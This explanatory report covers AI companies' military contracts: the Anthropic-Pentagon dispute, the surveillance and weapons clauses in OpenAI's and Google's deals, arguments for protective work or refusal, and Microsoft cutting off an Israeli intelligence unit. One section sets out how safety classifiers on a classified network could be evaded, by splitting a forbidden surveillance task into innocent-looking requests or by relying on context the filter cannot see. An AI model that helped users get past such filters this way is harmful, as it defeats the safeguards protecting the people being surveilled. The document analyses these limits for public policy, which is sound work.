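The Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting limits at all, and Michael accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the US military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". Limiting areas of use is different from making operational decisions, but as Luckey points out, someone still has to interpret every limit.

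OpenAI's record supports this objection more strongly than Anthropic's does. Sixteen months after its 2024 ban on harming people and developing weapons, OpenAI agreed to all lawful military purposes with three red lines. Voters had no say in either policy, and people who welcome a company's limits today cannot be sure that the next chief executive will keep them.

Even so, when a company publishes a limit in advance, the government can refuse the deal and everyone else can criticise the limit. Unaccountable power is a greater worry when a company applies unwritten limits case by case. Michael feared this after the Maduro raid, but Amodei denies that Anthropic ever did it.

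### What the limits leave out

Opponents of military work make the opposite complaint, that a short list of forbidden uses makes every other use look respectable. They can cite Anthropic's own statements. The company supports all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions, and said in February that, as far as it knew, those exceptions had not affected a single government mission. A critic can reasonably ask what the limits had achieved by then, apart from making the rest of the work easier to defend. Planning air strikes, for instance, falls under neither exception if a human approves each target.

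Anthropic later lost its place at the Pentagon because of its limits, so they were real constraints. But a company's willingness to lose business over its limits does not make the work they permit right, and each use has to be justified separately.

The surveillance limit also protects only Americans. Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and OpenAI's added wording covers "U.S. persons and nationals". This leaves room for surveillance under Section 702, which targets non-Americans believed to be outside the United States, including anyone who uses an American company's email or cloud storage. An agency could also buy the same kinds of records about people in Nairobi or Berlin and have a model profile them in the same way without breaching either company's limit.

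This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, since people usually think of such rights as belonging to everyone, whatever their nationality. A better justification is that surveillance at home is more dangerous, because a government can arrest its own citizens and use what it learns about journalists and opponents to stay in power. It has fewer ways to do this to people abroad, and some spying on foreign states is part of ordinary defence.

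That defence supports a stricter rule at home, but it does not support having no rule abroad. A company could allow intelligence work against particular foreign targets and still refuse to profile whole populations. The gap also matters in allied countries, because both companies drew up these terms for an American customer. Neither company's statement on the Pentagon dispute addresses what the company would do if a British agency wanted to profile Britons.

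## The views that companies should only protect, or should refuse

Some people think that when companies work for security agencies, they should do only work that protects people, rather than anything their red lines don't forbid. Such a company could repair software, watch for outbreaks of disease and help governments test models, but it would not supply weapons, targeting or surveillance. Google's AI principles came fairly close to this position between 2018 and February 2025. Others go further and want companies to refuse military and intelligence work altogether.

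### Putting protective technology first

The protective view rests on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought that people could rarely stop a technology that many groups wanted, but could often influence the order in which technologies arrived. In biology, that means speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slowing down work on biological weapons. The world is safer if the vaccines arrive before the weapons, even if both eventually arrive.

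A frontier AI company has some control over whether defenders get a new model before attackers do, because it decides who gets access and when. If the maintainers of important software get a model that can find flaws a few months early, they can fix them before attackers have the same tool.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has developed the idea into a programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. People's pocket air testers receive an update that lets them recognise the new virus, air filters slow its spread, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. The disease fades within two months. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Matt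 Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, called d/acc one of the most important ideas in the world, according to 80,000 Hours, and his start-up incubator launched a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

Buterin's version is harder than Bostrom's for a security contractor to satisfy. Bostrom is concerned with whether protection will arrive before harm, while Buterin also cares whether a technology spreads power or concentrates it. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects safety laws to exempt them and the companies that work closely with them. If a company reported newly found software flaws only to an intelligence agency, that might help the agency defend government networks, but everyone else would depend on the agency's goodwill. Buterin's reasoning supports fixing the flaws for everyone who uses the software.

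### Telling protection from harm

All of this assumes that people can recognise a protective use and keep it separate from harmful ones. Sometimes they can. For example, a sensor that detects a virus in sewage is of little use to someone who wants to spread one. Testing models is less clear-cut, because testers have to learn how to get dangerous help out of a model before they can measure the danger.

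Software is harder still. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, concludes that AI does not inevitably help either side more, and recommends research that gives defenders the advantage. This is good support for differential development as a government policy, but a company still has to judge each tool separately.

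People also disagree about what counts as protection. In 2021 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, asked software engineers about military uses of AI. According to CSET, RAND's "protective and non battlefield" category of uses included disaster relief and financial audits, but also the use of force to intercept unmanned weapons. Most people would probably call shooting down an incoming drone protective, but good defences can make a state more willing to attack, because it has less reason to fear retaliation.

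Another objection is that protective help frees an agency's resources for other work. If a company repairs a military's networks, the military can move its own engineers to offensive operations. But selling the military food also frees its resources, and secure networks are worth having anyway. The objection doesn't rule out protective work, but it is a reason to prefer work that also benefits hospitals and power companies.

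The bigger difficulty is that frontier AI companies mostly sell general models. The same model can repair a program, summarise intercepted messages and help to plan an air strike. A company that followed the protective view could supply a narrow tool for finding and repairing flaws, or run that service itself, but it could not treat a contract to put a general model on a classified network as defensive. The view therefore rules out much of what the companies have agreed to supply to the Pentagon.

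### Who wants companies to refuse

The broadest calls for refusal came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees wrote that the company "should not be in the business of war". Some Microsoft employees asked their company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing project, but Microsoft won the contract in 2019. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he was "very firmly against" military use of AI. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) describes these protests.

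Employees' letters in 2026 mostly stopped short of asking companies to refuse all military work. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that staff at the two companies urged them to refuse only domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, which is Anthropic's position. In April more than 600 Google employees went further and asked the company to turn down all classified work for the Pentagon (Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026)). They argued that Google cannot monitor its models on classified networks that have no connection to the outside world, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

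Campaigners also differ in what they want restricted. Stop Killer Robots wants international rules on autonomy in weapons. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, and to refuse contracts with any military that may be breaking international law. *The implicated scientist* (2026), by the Montreal AI researchers Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, comes closest to complete refusal. It urges their colleagues to avoid military funding and collaboration wherever they can.

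### Complicity in killing

The moral argument for refusal is that anyone who knowingly helps with a wrongful killing shares responsibility for it, even if someone else gives the order. A company that supplies a model for choosing targets is helping in this sense.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia extend the argument to AI researchers, who are much further from the battlefield. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject", someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because they gain funding, salaries and status from a field with close military ties. Their aim is to get researchers to use what influence they have, not to assign guilt.

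They do not exempt basic research, which is supposedly done with no particular use in mind. They cite a study by Widder and colleagues of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the "basic research" label shields scientists from moral questions about their work. In some of these calls, the Pentagon also asked applicants for a long-term relationship with the department, or for training that would prepare students for defence work.

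The Amnesty statement relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company that causes or contributes to abuses must stop, and one whose products are only linked to abuses should use its influence to end them. The second duty could justify staying in a contract if the company really had influence. The signatories doubt that it would have any, because a company may have little say over its product once it has signed.

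The complicity argument holds only if the killing is wrong. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia hold that killing any human does "profound, unrepairable harm", but most people think soldiers may kill to defend their country against an invasion. On that view, whether a company is complicit depends on the war and the target.

A company that supplies a general model may never learn what the model was used for. After an American air strike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept. The military may not know either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If neither the supplier nor the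 user can trace a model's part in an attack, the company cannot tell whether it contributed to a crime. This is a strong reason to refuse targeting work, at least until militaries keep better records. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to repair software or forecast epidemics.

### How a secret project can grow

Opponents also fear that a modest project will expand once it is classified, because the employees and voters who might object can no longer see it. An agency might first ask for a prototype, then for a version that works with secret data, and then for engineers to help soldiers use it. Each request is a small step from what the company already does.

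The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 partly fit this pattern. They began with prototypes and later expanded to include the blacked-out products and, in OpenAI's case, classified networks and engineers to support them. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know about the company's classified deal because management had never clearly announced it. The researcher feared that the military would use their work "in very different ways", without enough oversight.

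The records show that the contracts grew, but not that they shifted towards lethal uses. The hidden products could be targeting systems or payroll software. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can stop partway, though one that depended more on its Pentagon business might have been afraid to. People who think companies should never start can reasonably cite that risk.

### Money and the arms race

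The 2025 contracts were too small to explain much of the companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon. Google's parent company takes in $200 million in less than a day. The prospect of larger deals from a department with a budget of nearly a trillion dollars is a stronger attraction. Companies also fear the consequences of refusing. Nolan notes that Google can now tell its staff that rejecting the Pentagon's terms carries serious legal and business risks.

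Military funding may attract university researchers more directly. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to more than $4.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure was 95% of all such federal funding.

Critics also think companies help create the arms race they say they are responding to. A company warns that China will win unless the United States moves quickly. The government buys more AI and regulates it less, and China speeds up in response, which seems to confirm the warning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found this kind of language in major AI companies' advice to the US government on its AI Action Plan. It warns that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security produces a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

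The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is most concerned about how military work affects AI safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares military AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis during the Cold War, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and use the supposed AI race to justify lower standards. As a result, military systems could fail in battle or be easy for adversaries to break into.

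Like Michael, Khlaaf and Myers West object to technologists making decisions that belong to the public. But Michael would leave those decisions to the Pentagon under existing law, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West want public deliberation about how much risk is acceptable. They want military AI to meet the same safety standards as other defence systems and don't reject it in principle, so their argument supports withholding models that fall short rather than refusing forever.

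One company's refusal would probably not slow an arms race, because China would have little reason to respond while other American companies kept supplying the Pentagon. If all American companies refused, China might relax or might try to get ahead, and there is little evidence either way. International rules of the kind Stop Killer Robots wants have the advantage of restraining both sides.

### Whether refusing changes anything

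The usual reply to these arguments is that someone else will supply the military. This prediction has been fairly accurate. Project Maven continued without Google, and after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its main rivals quickly accepted them. Employees also have less power to stop such deals than they had in 2018. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened staff and that Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists through which they once organised.

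The reply that a rival would do the work anyway is much weaker as a moral defence. A getaway driver isn't excused because the gang knew another driver. A company needs an excuse only if the work is wrong, and a willing rival doesn't make wrong work right. A rival does limit how much good a refusal can do, but pressure sometimes still has an effect. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a campaign by Microsoft workers with helping to make the company reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

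A more serious reply is that refusing leaves the work to companies with fewer scruples. CNAS called Google's withdrawal from Maven a "great moral hazard" for this reason. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the JEDI bid partly by arguing that it would let the company take part in the debate about responsible use.

Events in 2026 give this reply some support. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, says Google's classified deal seems to contain weaker guarantees than OpenAI's. He told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. So the terms did not improve after Anthropic left. But Anthropic could not get the Pentagon to accept its limits even when it had no rival on the classified networks. A company that stays to be a good influence should therefore be able to name something it has changed.

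### What AI professionals said they would do

Despite the protests, fewer than a quarter of the people who answered a CSET survey of AI workers felt negative about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding. About 38% felt positive and nearly 40% were neutral. The results are rough, because CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas between March and May 2020, and only 160 replied.

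Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% (18 of 21) were willing to work on the project, compared with 81% when the relief effort was global. Only 42% (8 of 19) were willing to work on augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. These groups were tiny. People were also less keen on improving the Pentagon's back-office operations than on disaster relief, so combat was not the only thing that made them less willing.

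In answer to an open-ended question about the best reason to take part, about 65% of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research or funding. The most common reason against taking part was fear of causing harm, which 59% gave, followed by restrictions on research, such as limits on publishing. A majority said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, and just over 40% said the same if the project was defensive. Very few would have resigned or protested publicly over a contract they disliked. Most of these answers are closer to the protective view than to complete refusal.

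Later surveys found broadly similar views. RAND's 2021 survey drew 1,178 responses, a response rate of about 1%. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in mid-2024, most of them at universities. They were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for health or education, and two thirds thought the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

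All three surveys predate Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The 2026 letters are more recent, but they show only the views of people who signed.

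## Whether contracts and technical safeguards can hold a government to limits

OpenAI published several paragraphs of its agreement with the Department of War on 28 February 2026 and added two sentences on 2 March. The rest is secret. In March The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only "snippets", so outsiders could not check its claims. Unnamed sources told Axios the day after OpenAI announced the additions that the two sides had not yet formally signed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). In September an OpenAI spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's three red lines. The amended contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, before the additions, so it does not show the final wording.

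### What the published clauses forbid

The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". On its own, this phrase forbids only illegal uses, and the department's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is legal. They and the department's inspectors are also best placed to notice a breach. A court would get involved only if someone affected found out and sued. Altman has said that it is not OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders regardless of the Pentagon's view. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi could not reconcile these statements.

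The weapons clause forbids the department to let the models "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" already "requires human control". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that Altman's public commitment on weapons is close to existing Pentagon policy. That policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every attack. The department writes its own policy, so it could narrow the ban without asking OpenAI. The clause on other "high-stakes decisions" has the same weakness.

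This is narrower than the red line OpenAI announced, which rules out directing autonomous weapons and has no such condition. The officers who set up the weapon are the most likely to notice a breach, since OpenAI would see only what they asked the model.

The February wording on surveillance was weak because it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraints. The March wording is much better. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of Americans at home, and the department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought. On a plain reading, that would forbid the profiling of a whole city described earlier.

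Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thinks that if the department acts in good faith, the new wording goes usefully beyond current law. But he also imagined how an "evil" department lawyer might get around it, in comments that thezvi reproduces:

1. The clause mentions FISA, the foreign intelligence law, where "surveillance" has a technical meaning to do with intercepting communications. The lawyer argues that studying bought location records is data analysis, not surveillance.
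2. "Tracking" means following someone in particular over time. Asking once which people in Tulsa had a certain phone near a certain street on 2 March follows nobody.
3. "Monitoring" also has to continue over time, so a single search is not monitoring either.

The argument about "surveillance" is hard to reconcile with the clause, which explicitly mentions bought data. The argument about single searches is more worrying, because the published text does not define tracking or monitoring, and an agency could learn a great deal from many separate searches.

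The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create another gap. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, shared a law firm chief executive's informal opinion that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. If an analyst studied a foreign group's contacts and the search included thousands of Americans, the department could say it had not meant to include them. To show otherwise, someone would need to know why the analyst ran the search, and that information would normally stay inside the department.

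OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for intercepting communications, will not use the service without a new agreement. But this assurance appears in OpenAI's summary, not in the two sentences of contract language it published that day. Even if the assurance is binding, intelligence staff elsewhere in the military could still use the models and might pass their results to the NSA. OpenAI could probably check who holds accounts, but it would find it much harder to trace where a finished report went.

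OpenAI claims that the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions on this point disagree. The published surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" law, which would normally mean the law in force when someone uses the system. The agreement does cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but for its requirement to test weapons before deployment. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. Unless an unpublished section freezes the rules, the government could relax them and then do what they used to forbid without breaching the agreement.

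If the department did break the terms, OpenAI says it could end the contract, though it does not expect to need to.

### What OpenAI can see on a classified network

OpenAI's main answer to these criticisms is that the contract is only one of several protections. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack (the technical safeguards around the model), and that the way it runs the model lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

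In a cloud-only deployment, the model runs in a data centre and military users send it requests. OpenAI does not hand over copies for "edge" devices, such as laptops, vehicles or drones. This gives OpenAI some control, because every request passes through a system where it can install filters and update the model. It could do neither if the military had its own copy on a drone. But OpenAI cannot tell from running the model what people do with the answers.

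Classifiers, the smaller models that check requests and answers, could catch an openly forbidden request, such as one for a list of everyone in an American city who attended a protest. They would have difficulty when a violation depends on facts outside the text. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone codes and asks which phones were at the same address overnight. The text may not show whether the owners are American, whether the agency bought the data or whether a judge approved the search. The analyst could also split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking requests.

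Staff with security clearances can ask about the context that a classifier lacks. But a clearance normally lets people see only what they need for their own work, and OpenAI's engineers are there partly to help the military use the product. If they saw something wrong, they could report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but they could not lawfully tell the public or colleagues without clearances. OpenAI has not published how many of these staff there are or which records they can read. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the contract might cover this.

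It is also unclear whether OpenAI is allowed to block lawful requests. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought so hard over wording because both believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design safeguards that block lawful and otherwise safe requests. They may be wrong, and OpenAI seems to expect the Pentagon to respect its safety stack's refusals. But if they are right, the safeguards can block only what the contract already forbids.

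This makes the March wording more valuable than Carson's loopholes suggest. The wording gives OpenAI a contractual reason to build filters that block the use of bought data. An analyst would then have to get past the filter as well as find a clever reading of the clause. OpenAI's engineers also decide in practice, at least at first, what counts as "tracking". Michael's complaint about Anthropic, that a private company was interpreting the limits on military work, applies here too.

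OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is hard to verify from public information. thezvi reports that Claude Gov already had trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and company engineers on site, though it is not known whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed them.

### Why a model can help plan a strike from a data centre

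OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That argument is good in the case of a drone that loses radio contact, which would have to rely on its own software. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current large language models are too big and too slow to run on something like a drone.

A model can help choose a target without guiding the weapon that hits it. Suppose an officer wants to destroy an enemy's rocket launchers. A model in a data centre reads drone reports and intercepted messages, lists 40 places where launchers are probably hidden, ranks them and suggests a weapon for each. The officer approves the list, and another program sends the coordinates to missiles that need only ordinary guidance. The model's ranking largely determines what the missiles hit, even though the model runs only in the data centre.

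OpenAI's published terms do not forbid this if the officer makes the decision, and they set no minimum time for making it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons because it fears that an operator with less time would become a rubber stamp.

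Cloud-only deployment may not rule out every autonomous weapon. A drone with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model hundreds of miles away. Preventing that would depend on the conditional weapons clause and OpenAI's filters. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the cloud restriction makes no difference because the military would run these models in the cloud anyway.

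### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The released contract documents raise the question of how much freedom OpenAI has to set those filters. One of them, an expanded version of the contract labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates" for military users. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) also describes a form, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

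OpenAI and the Pentagon both call the document a draft. Evans said that the department seemed to have proposed it, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the released contract was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

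The Pentagon almost certainly asked for the wording, since OpenAI said so in its own denial. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. Even if it did, the amendment of 27 February may have replaced that wording.

The request could have a legitimate purpose. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team, and soldiers have reasonable questions that a public chatbot might decline. But a general target for low refusals would make it awkward for OpenAI to block surveillance or weapons requests, because correct refusals would also count against the target.

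### What Google and xAI accepted

Google reached its classified agreement, also for "all lawful use", in late April 2026. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes part of the wording, as reported by The Information. Both sides agree that the government "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control of it.

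This wording covers more than OpenAI's published weapons clause in one respect, because it expressly includes target selection. But "should not" is usually weaker in a contract than "shall not", and the condition about oversight can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons. Neither side has published a definition of "appropriate". thezvi reports that Anthropic's lawyers had rejected similar wording, "as appropriate", as a loophole.

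Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its own. This is probably the most important difference between the two deals, because a filter offers little protection if the customer can have it changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that on the available evidence Google's agreement looks "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock broadly agrees, but warns that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine the company's promises.

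A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still holds that nobody should use AI for either purpose without appropriate human oversight. Google can still decline particular projects. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. That decision kept Google's engineers off the project, but it does not limit what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

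Much less is known about xAI. It had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work by 23 February, before OpenAI or Google, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). There is no public record of xAI setting limits of its own, and the government has not yet released the company's classified agreement.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

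At least one technology company has enforced its terms against a state's intelligence service. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The customer was Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's internal slogan was "A million calls an hour", according to a Guardian follow-up, republished by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company was also under pressure from investors and from employees, some of whom wanted it to end all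 work for the Israeli military.

Microsoft had failed to find this itself. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that internal and external reviews, including interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. But the recordings were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

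After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. The investigators looked at the company's own accounts, documents and messages, and found storage and AI use that supported parts of the story. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access".

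OpenAI is better placed than Microsoft in one way, since its classifiers are supposed to check the content of requests. But it would be less likely to get the kind of help Microsoft got from journalists, because anyone who leaked details of a classified American programme would risk prison. Microsoft also had a simpler rule to enforce, because it didn't have to prove that the surveillance was intentional.

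The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the army's capabilities had suffered "no damage" (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but their account fits the timing of the move. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other software and cloud services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in 2026 that the company had still not explained which services it had suspended (EFF).

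Microsoft itself changed more. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter reviews before national security contracts, regular checks as the work or the political situation changes, and closer attention to how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. Staff can now report concerns anonymously. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

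Investigators in that case asked whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that, according to the Guardian, they also asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face a similar conflict if they work beside soldiers every day and are also supposed to report them.

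Berger welcomes companies' power to restrain abusive surveillance, but warns that if they often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially foreign ones. Israel's defence ministry has already moved in that direction. The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that the ministry's technology units have shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Those two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel specifically to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

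## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was refusing its own government, so it risked more than Microsoft, which had little to fear from Israel's Unit 8200 when it cut off the unit's services. The US government could punish Anthropic as well as replace it, and it tried to do both.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use. The fullest public account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. By January 2026, its policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and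 offensive cyber operations.

Amodei and Michael began exchanging draft wording by email on 4 December. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order on 9 January. Six days later, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic wanted. He also offered more than once to help the military move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong choice.

The two limits were weaker in practice than the fight over them suggests. Lin found that they were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what military users asked. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything, so it offered less protection than thezvi described.

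Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were insecure. But he said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

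Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Michael wrote a four-page justification afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March (6 March according to the appeals court), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed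 DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law. Congress gave different courts the job of reviewing them, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
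| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage and malicious changes, but also acts that "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

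The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the D.C. Circuit was not hearing an appeal of Lin's ruling. Lin had already suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought it would be worse for a court to manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

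### Judge Lin's finding of unlawful retaliation

The first ground for Lin's August ruling is free speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

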